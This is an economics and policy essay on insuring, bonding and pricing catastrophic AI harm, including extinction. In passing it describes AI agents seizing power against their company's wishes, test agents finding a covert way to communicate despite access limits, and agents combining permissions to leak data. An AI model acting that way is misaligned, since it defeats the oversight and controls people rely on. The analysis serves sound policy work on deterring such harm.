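| The five developers together | nothing | $4.4 billion | $15 billion |
| State | nothing | nothing | $184.4 billion |
| Nobody, unless the developer has other assets | nothing | nothing | $300 billion |

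Victims of the $5 billion accident would receive full payment without any public money. After the $500 billion accident, private parties would pay about 3% of the damage and the state 37%, leaving 60% uncovered. Raising the state's limit to $500 billion would protect the victims, but at taxpayers' expense.

The scheme creates moral hazard for the largest accidents. Once damage passes $15.6 billion, the responsible developer owes $3.2 billion whether the final figure is $16 billion or $500 billion. Making the developer repay its competitors and the state would restore some of its incentive to prevent larger losses, but only up to the point of bankruptcy. Beyond that, only a fee charged in advance can provide the incentive. If the $500 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the state's expected payout is $184 million a year. A fee covering only that amount would leave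 out the $300 billion in damage that victims would bear. To give developers the right incentive, the fee should reflect all damage above the private layers, or about $484 million a year.

Even at that rate, the state would need about 380 years to collect $184.4 billion, so it would have to borrow most of the money or raise taxes after an early accident. Refusing to offer a guarantee wouldn't remove this exposure. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to deny relief after a major disaster, so taxpayers already back the industry without charging it. Stepping in may also make economic sense, since Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. But a formal guarantee with no fee would make large accidents cheaper for developers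 and their investors, so the fee should start before the guarantee or at the same time.

### Bills of 2025 and 2026

The most prominent American bills rely on lawsuits, testing and disclosure instead. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers and deployers liable for harm and create a right to sue under federal law, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that includes strict liability and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit what a developer owes. Stronger liability would help Friedman's scheme, which takes effect only after a court holds someone responsible, but it wouldn't enable an insolvent developer to pay.

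The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, comes closer to shared liability. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could collect the full sum from any frontier developer that helped create the model, including the maker of an earlier version. Friedman would also charge competitors that had no part in creating the model. The bill has no advance fee, compulsory insurance or public backstop.

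Other proposals would reduce what developers owe. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill went back to a Senate committee in May 2026. In March, the White House asked Congress to shield developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

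The summer's incidents strengthened the case in Congress for liability. Grande's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (2026) reports that on 30 September senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers. Senate leaders have also discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, though Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which provides for testing, outside evaluation and court orders to halt the most dangerous models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

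A public backstop would be difficult to create even if Congress were willing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares a backstop with mutual pools and catastrophe bonds. It concludes that a backstop could cover the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act. CSIS recommends preparing one in stages and collecting incident data first, since Congress would otherwise be setting its terms "in the dark". States have taken first steps toward collecting this data. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

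## Putting a money value on civilization-scale harm

An advance fee equals the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost, and Weil's formula for punitive damages uses the same product. When a disaster could kill billions of people, the cost depends on what the regulator or jury decides to count. Economists have counted lost output, lost lives and how much people would pay to avoid the danger, and their methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

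### Lost output

The most familiar method adds up the goods and services people would otherwise have produced. Trout and colleagues use it for their estimate, mentioned earlier, that $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of American output. They measure five-year GDP at risk, which is the total shortfall in GDP over five years compared with an earlier forecast. A loss of $3 trillion would be about 2% of American output over that time.

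Most of this loss would come from how insurers, businesses and investors react. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so a loss of confidence in AI could hurt investors who never meant to invest in it.

The estimate describes a bad scenario, and its scale comes partly from studies of cyber catastrophes. It implies a total loss of about 30 times the direct damage, while the figures given earlier for the attacks of 11 September 2001 imply a ratio of less than three. An AI disaster might spread further through the economy, but a ratio ten times as high needs stronger evidence than that comparison provides.

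Output is also a poor measure of the harm from deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that COVID-19 killed 1.3 million Americans and that the fall in economic activity cost nearly 4% of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $1.2 trillion. If each death is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the deaths cost $13 trillion, about eleven times as much.

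Valuing extinction by the output it would destroy gives a finite figure. Suppose world output is a round $100 trillion a year and would have stayed there forever. If the regulator discounts future output at 3% a year, the loss is $100 trillion / 0.03, or about $3.3 quadrillion. At 7% it is about $1.4 quadrillion. But this method counts people only as producers, so the death of a retired person adds nothing to the loss.

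### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one life saved.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from people's behavior, such as what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones wrote in 2025 that American agencies routinely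 use $10 million or more.

A figure for the whole world has to be an assumption, because poorer people can pay less to reduce their risks. If the average is $1 million for each of the 8.2 billion people alive, everyone's death costs

8.2 billion × $1 million = $8.2 quadrillion,

and a one-in-a-million chance of it costs $8.2 billion. Using $11.8 million for everyone would raise the second figure to $97 billion, but it would assume that poor people would pay sums they don't have. Using each country's own figure would avoid that, but it would count a death in Bangladesh as a smaller loss than a death in Switzerland.

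The American judge Richard Posner used the value of life this way in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and argued that society should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid risks of extinction. Under his approach, a regulator can't dismiss a risk only because it is unlikely. On these figures, an agency that ignored a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be ignoring an expected cost of $8.2 billion.

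### Why small personal risks may not scale up

The VSL comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and it may not apply to large risks or to everyone's death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death usually can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The amount people will pay levels off as it approaches everything they own. The $8.2 quadrillion figure is about 16 times the $500 trillion assumed earlier for all the world's wealth, so nobody could pay it. The $8.2 billion figure is easier to defend, because it is $1 from each person to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

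Extremely small risks can cause the opposite problem. In *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016) discuss an experiment that Olivier Chanel ran in 1998 and 2009. He asked people whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills for $220,000, knowing that one pill was deadly. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is valued at one cent. Anyone who refuses the offer acts as if their life were worth more than $220 trillion. Blasco and Chichilnisky argue that risk aversion can't explain the answers and that economists need a different kind of utility function. But the question was hypothetical, and people might refuse because the idea frightens them or because they doubt that only one pill is deadly, so a refusal is weak evidence of what they would pay for safety.

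When a worker accepts a dangerous job, the worker's children and friends will probably survive even if the worker dies. Extinction would kill them too, so a parent might pay more to prevent it than to prevent an equal risk to the parent alone. The manner of death also matters, according to Shulman and Thornley. The US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to a nuclear winter or an engineered plague. Both points suggest that $8.2 billion is too low, but neither provides a replacement figure.

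A regulator could avoid pricing extinction by setting a maximum acceptable probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses this approach for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, and considers limits well below one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. If extinction is valued at $8.2 quadrillion, a one-in-a-quadrillion annual risk has an expected cost of $8.20 a year. The paper concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find such a limit too strict, because the experiments have scientific value. Anyone who insists on the limit must either think extinction far worse than a loss of $8.2 quadrillion or reject multiplying its probability by a sum of money.

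### Martin and Pindyck on several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several dangers, along with pandemics and nuclear war, that society might pay to avoid. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that valuing each one separately is a mistake. They measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption it would give up, now and forever, to prevent it.

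In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Consumption today is 1. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so each further loss reduces welfare by more than the one before. If society prevents neither catastrophe, future consumption is 1/4 and total welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.

If society gives up a share w of its consumption at both dates to prevent one of them, total welfare is

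−(1 + 2)/(1 − w),

which equals −5 when w is 40%. Society would therefore pay up to 40% to prevent either catastrophe alone. By the same calculation, it would pay 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% that the separate figures add up to.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because society would give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe alone. But welfare is higher if society prevents only one (−4.62) than if it prevents both (−4.73). After paying for the first project, society would give up only a third of its remaining consumption for the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

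Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. Society would pay 33% to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other will also happen. The second catastrophe would make people poorer, so they have more reason to protect what they would have left.

Ranking projects by their benefits can miss the best policy. In an example with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, and it is the right choice if society can prevent only one. But the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and leave the first.

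These effects matter only when the projects are large compared with the economy, or when there are many of them. A regulator can safely price a fee of a few billion dollars in isolation, but not a safety programme that takes a tenth of national income, because the country will want to spend money on pandemics too. The 2015 model also counts only lost consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, a later draft by Pindyck and Martin (2017), adds deaths to the model.

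### Jones on AI and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has asked two questions about AI. One is how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in final form in 2024, assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as

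δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists often describe this with a parameter η. A higher η means that an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of someone who is already rich, and it also means stronger risk aversion. At η = 1, v doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. At η = 2, the value in Martin and Pindyck's example, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and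 a half years and carries a 4% risk. The same VSL can therefore justify either risk, depending on η, which can't be estimated from accident records.

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once under either assumption, because v is already above the new limit of 5. Jones says he made up both percentages. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would extend their lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

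Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much society should spend to make it safer. In the main case, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States. This would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

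The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values for each assumption. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. Spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best level falls to zero if the assumed chance of extinction is lowered to 0.1%.

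The 8.1% is therefore an average over guesses. The hardest guess to check is how much safety a given sum would buy, because nobody has tried spending a large share of GDP on AI safety. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure but that it is far higher than current spending. His model supports that claim better than it supports any particular percentage. The model also estimates what a whole country should spend, which can be very different from what one developer should post as collateral.

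### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones treats the chance of extinction as a known number. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when people don't know how likely a disaster is. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents the dismal theorem, under which ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give an infinite answer.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the steps. Let C be future consumption after subtracting all the damage from a disaster, with today's consumption equal to 1. Society's utility is

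U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η).

An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η) times as much as it is today. At η = 2, a person whose consumption has fallen to a tenth values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before. The amount that society would give up now to have one more certain unit in the future is the average of this value over all possible futures:

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)],

where β is a discount for the delay. If y is the logarithm of C and f(y) is its probability density, this becomes

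E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy, with y running over all values.

A collapse of consumption corresponds to a large negative y, where e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. If y follows a normal distribution with a known variance, f(y) shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the average is finite. But people have to estimate the variance from a limited record. Once they allow for every variance consistent with that record, the tail of f(y) shrinks only as a power of y. The exponential grows faster than any power shrinks, so the average is infinite.

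Weitzman keeps the figure finite by assuming consumption can't fall below a floor, D, which he connects to the VSL. Under the theorem, the amount society would give up grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. Suppose η is 2 and consumption has a one-in-a-million chance of falling to the floor. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, this chance adds 0.01 to the average value of an extra unit of consumption, which would otherwise be about 1. With a floor of 0.1%, it adds 1, and with a floor of 0.01%, it adds 100.

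The monetary loss here can never exceed everything people have, unlike the infinite-mean losses in earlier sections. The infinity comes from how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have almost nothing. More data make the tail thinner but never remove it, and Weitzman argued that the tail's effect could easily outweigh the discounting of distant losses.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the Yale economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. For it to apply, the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such a collapse must fall slowly enough. According to the science writer Ronald Bailey in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total*, Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman assumes societies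 would spend unlimited amounts to avert a tiny risk. People's behaviour supports this objection, since they drive to work and take dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay. The VSL is finite only because they accept such risks.

A limit on how bad things can get also removes the infinity. In Jones's models, death has a utility of zero and an ordinary American life has a positive, finite utility, so extinction is a finite loss. At η = 2, his formula for the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average, so utility reaches zero when consumption falls to a seventh of that average. With a floor at that level, an extra dollar is never worth more than 49 times what it is worth today, and a one-in-a-million chance of collapse hardly changes that dollar's average value. But the floor is about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less without considering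 their lives worthless. A worldwide estimate therefore needs a lower floor, which someone has to choose.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The theorem is more useful as a warning than for setting a price, because it shows that a cost-benefit analysis of extinction can depend mostly on a worst-case assumption the analyst may barely have considered.

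*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) reaches an infinite value more directly, by measuring how long destruction lasts as well as how much there is. Permanent ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. But almost every policy carries some chance of ruin, including a ban on a technology that might have stopped a pandemic. If every such chance counts as infinite harm, a regulator can't choose between policies by comparing their harms. The argument may support banning an activity, but it can't be used to set the size of a bond.

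### Future generations

The estimates so far count only people who are alive now, except for one line in Jones's table and the endless stream of world output. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. How much that adds to the harm depends on the discount rate and on whether their absence counts as a loss.

American agencies have used discount rates from 2% to 7% a year, which they justify by what the money could earn elsewhere and by people's preference for having things sooner. Suppose a generation as large as today's lives every 100 years from now on, and every life is worth the same amount when it is lived. At 3%, the next generation is worth 5.2% as much as the present one, and all future generations together are worth 5.5%. At 2% they are together worth 16%, and at 7% about 0.1%. With no discounting, a thousand future generations are worth a thousand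 times as much as the present one.

People can reasonably prefer to have things sooner in their own lives, but that preference is a weak reason to count people less because they will be born later. The growth of invested money is a better reason to discount future costs, but it doesn't mean that a death in 2126 matters only a twentieth as much as a death now.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it is bad if people never exist. On one view, a future with more good lives is better, so extinction is an overwhelming loss. On another, nobody suffers by not being born, so extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills. Some people who accept neither view still think extinction is especially bad because it would end everything that earlier generations worked to pass on. That loss is hard to express as an amount of money per person.

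Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle how much the loss of future generations counts. If it counts overwhelmingly, a tiny reduction in the risk seems to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, a problem similar to one Posner had recognised. Shulman and Thornley mention paying researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, and training people in sealed colonies to rebuild civilization. Voters would reject such a programme, so the two base their case for reducing the risk on present lives alone.

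They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

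Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They assume the measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

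The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, the measures must cut the risk by at least about 0.06 points to pass the test. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, a cut of 0.025 points would be enough. The conclusion therefore holds up fairly well against doubts about the value of life, but it depends on knowing that the measures work. The calculation also leaves out deaths outside the United States, so the case for several countries sharing the cost is stronger.

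### How each choice changes the size of a bond

Suppose a developer's new model adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and a regulator sets the developer's bond equal to the expected cost. The bond then depends on what the regulator counts:

| What the regulator counts | Cost of extinction | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| World output, discounted at 7% | $1.4 quadrillion | $1.4 billion |
| World output, discounted at 3% | $3.3 quadrillion | $3.3 billion |
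| 330 million Americans at $11.8 million each | $3.9 quadrillion | $3.9 billion |
| Everyone alive at $1 million each | $8.2 quadrillion | $8.2 billion |
| The same, plus future generations discounted at 3% | $8.7 quadrillion | $8.7 billion |
| Everyone alive at $11.8 million each | $97 quadrillion | $97 billion |
| Everyone alive and 1,000 future generations at $1 million each, undiscounted | $8.2 quintillion | $8.2 trillion |
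| Weitzman's theorem with no floor on consumption | infinite | infinite |

A regulator that uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) and counts only people alive today would set a bond between $3.9 billion and $97 billion. Including future generations at an ordinary discount rate changes the bond by less than the uncertainty about the VSL does, but including them without discounting multiplies the bond by about a thousand.

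The probability can matter even more. If the developer's model carried a 1% risk, as in Jones's main case, instead of a one-in-a-million risk, every finite bond in the table would be 10,000 times larger. At $1 million a life, the developer would have to post $82 trillion, about a sixth of the world's total wealth, which is assumed to be $500 trillion.

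## Whether any finite stake can deter civilization-scale harm

No developer could post $82 trillion, but a much smaller stake might still deter one. In the earlier $10 billion example, a stake worth 2% of the harm was enough to induce a cheap precaution. A more serious objection is that some people might gain more from a catastrophe than they could forfeit, or might escape forfeiture by succeeding in causing one.

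### The argument, premise by premise

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stake deters an act only if the poster's expected forfeiture is at least as large as its expected gain.
2. Nobody can post a stake larger than their wealth.
3. Some catastrophic acts bring a gain larger than any possible stake, or leave nobody able to collect the stake afterwards.
4. Therefore no finite stake deters those acts.

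If the person posting a stake is risk-neutral and has nothing else to lose, the stake deters them only if the forfeiture outweighs the gain. Most people don't fit that description. They also fear prison, and few want to kill anyone. The argument therefore shows only that a stake can't deter certain acts by itself, and other deterrents may still work.

A company can generally lose no more than it owns, even if it borrows to post a larger bond. American law has required bonds from federal construction contractors since 1935, and a surety company often guarantees them. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) puts the usual fee at 1–5% of the bond. A surety works more like a lender than an insurer. It expects the contractor to repay whatever it pays out, so it prefers contractors who can. If the contractor can't repay, the surety bears the loss,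 and the larger bond hasn't given the contractor any more to lose.

The argument depends on the third premise, which is an empirical claim. No one has yet used AI to take over a country, so both the gain and the chance of success are guesses. The conclusion also covers only acts that fit this premise, and some people who risk enormous disasters gain very little. For example, a deployer might risk a trillion-dollar accident to save a few million dollars, and a stake only has to outweigh that saving to deter the deployer.

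### A seizure of power, a shortcut and a skipped test

Suppose the leaders of an AI company consider using its agents to take control of a large country, and control would be worth $10 trillion to them. If they succeed, they also control the courts and the escrow holder, so they keep their stake. If they fail, they lose it. With a chance of success s, a gain G and a stake B, the stake deters them only if

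(1 − s) × B ≥ s × G.

At a 50% chance of success, the stake would have to be $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American output. At 90% it would be $90 trillion, and even at 1% it would be about $100 billion. If the chance were one in a million, $10 million would be enough, so collateral could in principle discourage hopeless attempts. But people who attempt coups already risk prison or death, and some want power so much that no sum of money would stop them.

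If the agents seized power against the company's wishes, taking the company's money afterwards would not stop them. The stake could only give the company a reason to be more careful beforehand.

A reckless shortcut is easier to deter. Suppose a deployer's agents adjust pumps and valves for hundreds of cities' water supplies, and its contract requires a human to approve every change to a safety setting. Skipping the approvals would save $5 million a year. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching this, the risk of losing a $20 million stake offsets the saving, whether the possible disaster would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion.

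This works because the deployer forfeits the stake for skipping the approvals, whether or not a disaster follows. If it forfeited the stake only after a disaster, and the shortcut raised the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a million, the stake would have to be $5 trillion. A stake forfeited only after human extinction would be useless at any size, because nobody would be left to collect it. For the worst harms, forfeiture has to depend on an earlier event that a judge can observe.

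The same is true of accidents. Suppose $1 million of testing a year would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident costing $10 trillion. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. If the developer forfeits its stake only after an accident, the stake must be at least $20 billion for testing to be worth the developer's money. But if auditors have a 50% chance of discovering that the developer skipped the tests, and it forfeits its stake when they do, a $2 million stake is enough.

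These small stakes deter only a poster who cares about losing the money. A firm about to go bankrupt may not care, because its creditors would take the escrow anyway. Trout notes that the prospect of a government bailout also limits what a firm expects to lose.

A single deployer that ignores its stake may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 deployers independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ignoring its stake, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A deterrent that works on 999 firms in 1,000 is excellent against bad payments but inadequate against a disaster that a single firm could cause.

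### Bonds sized to the worst case

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a way to set a stake when nobody knows how likely the harm is. A firm would post a bond equal to the cost of the largest environmental damage that its activity might plausibly cause. The money would stay in an interest-bearing escrow account until the firm proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

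Costanza and Cornwell would refund part of the bond whenever new evidence lowered the estimate of the worst case. Suppose a manufacturer sells a new solvent that might contaminate groundwater, and posts a bond of $500 million, the estimated worst-case damage. After five years of monitoring, scientists find that the solvent breaks down quickly and lower the estimate to $200 million. The manufacturer then gets back $300 million plus interest.

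According to Costanza and Cornwell, the bond costs the firm only the difference between what the money could have earned in the business and the interest on the escrow. They expect this difference to be minimal on average. But if the business earned 10% and the escrow paid 4%, the full bond would cost the manufacturer $30 million a year.

That cost gives the firm a reason to find out how dangerous its product is. Under the scheme in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989), the authority keeps the interest and spends it on public research. The firm then pays for its own research as long as it expects each extra dollar to reduce the cost of the bond by at least a dollar. At 5% interest, a $4 million study that reduced the bond by $100 million would save the firm $5 million in interest within a year.

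Perrings also expects research funded by firms to understate the harm. Costanza and Cornwell would therefore have a quasi-judicial body use independent science to decide on refunds, with the burden of proof on the firm.

Perrings defines the worst case as the worst outcome that the authority would not find too surprising. He points out that the Chernobyl meltdown may not have changed the probability of a similar accident elsewhere, but it made people much more willing to believe that one could happen. The bond includes the worst case without multiplying it by a probability.

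The bond for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then be $8.2 quadrillion instead of the $8.2 billion calculated earlier, and nobody could post that much. A developer's bond would therefore depend mainly on whether officials found extinction by AI believable, and experts disagree about that.

Refunds would also be harder to arrange for AI than for a solvent, which stays the same while scientists study it. Tests of an old model don't prove that its replacement is safe. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download may never be able to prove that nobody will use the model to cause a disaster.

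*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper; journal article 1993) compares environmental bonds with bonds that discourage workers from shirking. It focuses on moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. For example, an employer who can keep a worker's bond has a reason to accuse honest workers, and a good worker may not have the cash to post one. Similarly, an authority that kept forfeited bonds might find breaches too readily, and a careful AI start-up might be unable to raise the money. The law may also limit when an authority can keep a bond without proving that the firm caused harm.

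Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large firms and consider this desirable, because a firm that can't bear the possible damage shouldn't pass it on to the public. They suggest that small firms could post bonds together or switch to safer activities. A joint bond would help with moderate losses, but as the sections on pooling showed, it can fail when losses are very heavy-tailed or happen together.

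In practice, bonds often fall well short of the possible loss. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that full surety bonds on very large American projects priced out potential bidders. Some states therefore cut the requirement to as little as a quarter or a third of a project's cost. Costanza and Cornwell report that some mining bonds were so small that companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the site. If restoration costs $50 million and the bond is $10 million, the company saves $40 million by defaulting.

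Even so, James Boyd reviewed American bonding rules for potential polluters and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, though they could be better. This is good evidence that an imperfect bond can be worth having. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because regulators have far more experience with polluted sites and their cleanup costs.

### When a bond acts as a ban

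A bond can stop an activity long before it exceeds the firm's wealth. In the simplest version of Perrings's model, the firm goes ahead only if the yearly cost of the bond is no more than its expected profit after paying for its other capital. If π is that profit and r is the interest rate, the largest bond the firm will accept is

π / r.

At 5% interest, a firm that expects to make $10 million a year will accept a bond of up to $200 million, and one that expects to make $10 billion will accept up to $200 billion. A $1 billion bond would therefore keep the first firm out of the market and cost the second only $50 million a year, even if the second were more reckless.

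Perrings sees a bond's power to delay an activity as an advantage. A firm that finds the bond too expensive can do more research and start once the evidence has lowered the bond. Under an open prohibition, the firm might have to persuade legislators to change the law. A bond is therefore better suited to a danger that researchers can realistically measure within a few years.

If no foreseeable research could make the bond affordable, an open ban is more honest. Requiring an $8.2 quadrillion bond bans the activity while appearing to offer a permit. With an open ban, legislators have to say what they are forbidding and defend the decision. They can also make exceptions, such as for a university laboratory that studies dangerous models under strict supervision but could never afford a bond. A ban can also apply equally to rich and poor developers.

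A bond requirement is no easier to enforce than a ban, because a developer willing to break a ban could also operate without a bond. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof in the face of existential risks, and a state laboratory that posted a bond with its own treasury would risk very little. Restraining a government would take inspections or a treaty with other governments.

### Fitting the task to the stake

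A deployer can also reduce the worst-case loss to an amount its stake can cover. Suppose the purchasing firm gives its agent a separate account, and an employee tops it up to $40,000 each morning. The agent can buy only office supplies from approved merchants, and its access ends after five days. It can misspend at most $200,000, so the firm's $1 million escrow would cover the worst case for five such agents.

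Limits on access can also help with harms that no stake could deter. In the coup example, cutting the chance of success from 50% to one in a million would reduce the necessary stake from $10 trillion to $10 million. But nearly all of the protection would then come from the limits, and nobody could verify that the chance was that low. Someone outside the company would also have to control the limits, since its leaders could otherwise remove them before attempting a coup.

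A spending limit restricts how much money an agent handles but doesn't cap the damage it can do. An agent allowed to buy chemicals might spend $500 on the wrong one and destroy a $20 million warehouse. Whoever sets the limits has to consider what the agent can buy or control as well as how much it can spend.

Small permissions can also combine. One agent might be able to read customer records and another to send messages outside the firm. Neither could leak the records alone, but they could do it together if they can communicate. And 100 agents with a limit of $200,000 each could lose $20 million if the same fraudster deceived them all. A reviewer who checks each agent separately would miss both dangers.

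The limits can fail, as OpenAI's did when its test agents found a way to communicate before the Hugging Face attack. Suppose a set of limits has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and a failure would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from failure is then $1 million, five times the $200,000 that was supposed to be the worst case.

A stake can still help keep limits on an agent's access in place. Deployers will often want to loosen these limits, because an agent with wider access can do more valuable work. If a deployer forfeits its stake for granting unapproved access, which an auditor can detect before any harm occurs, the stake only has to outweigh what the deployer gains from that access. However, it won't prevent a failure that nobody knew was possible.

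### Bonds as signals and as permission

As the AI Frontiers commentary suggested, if a surety refuses to back a developer, or charges a very high price to do so, that may be a sign of danger. A refusal is weaker evidence of danger the more often sureties also refuse safe developers.

Suppose one proposed deployment in ten is dangerous, and sureties refuse 90% of the dangerous ones. If they also refuse 40% of the safe ones because they lack data or money, a refused deployment has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If they refuse only 5% of the safe ones, that chance is 67%. Refusals are therefore a weak signal in a new market and could become more informative as sureties gain experience. A regulator could also ask sureties why they refused, since a fault in the safeguards is more alarming than a lack of data.

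An accepted bond provides very little information about the largest risks. A surety that guarantees $20 million can lose no more than that, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds at most $20 to its expected loss. The surety has no financial reason to investigate that risk, and it would never have to pay if extinction occurred.

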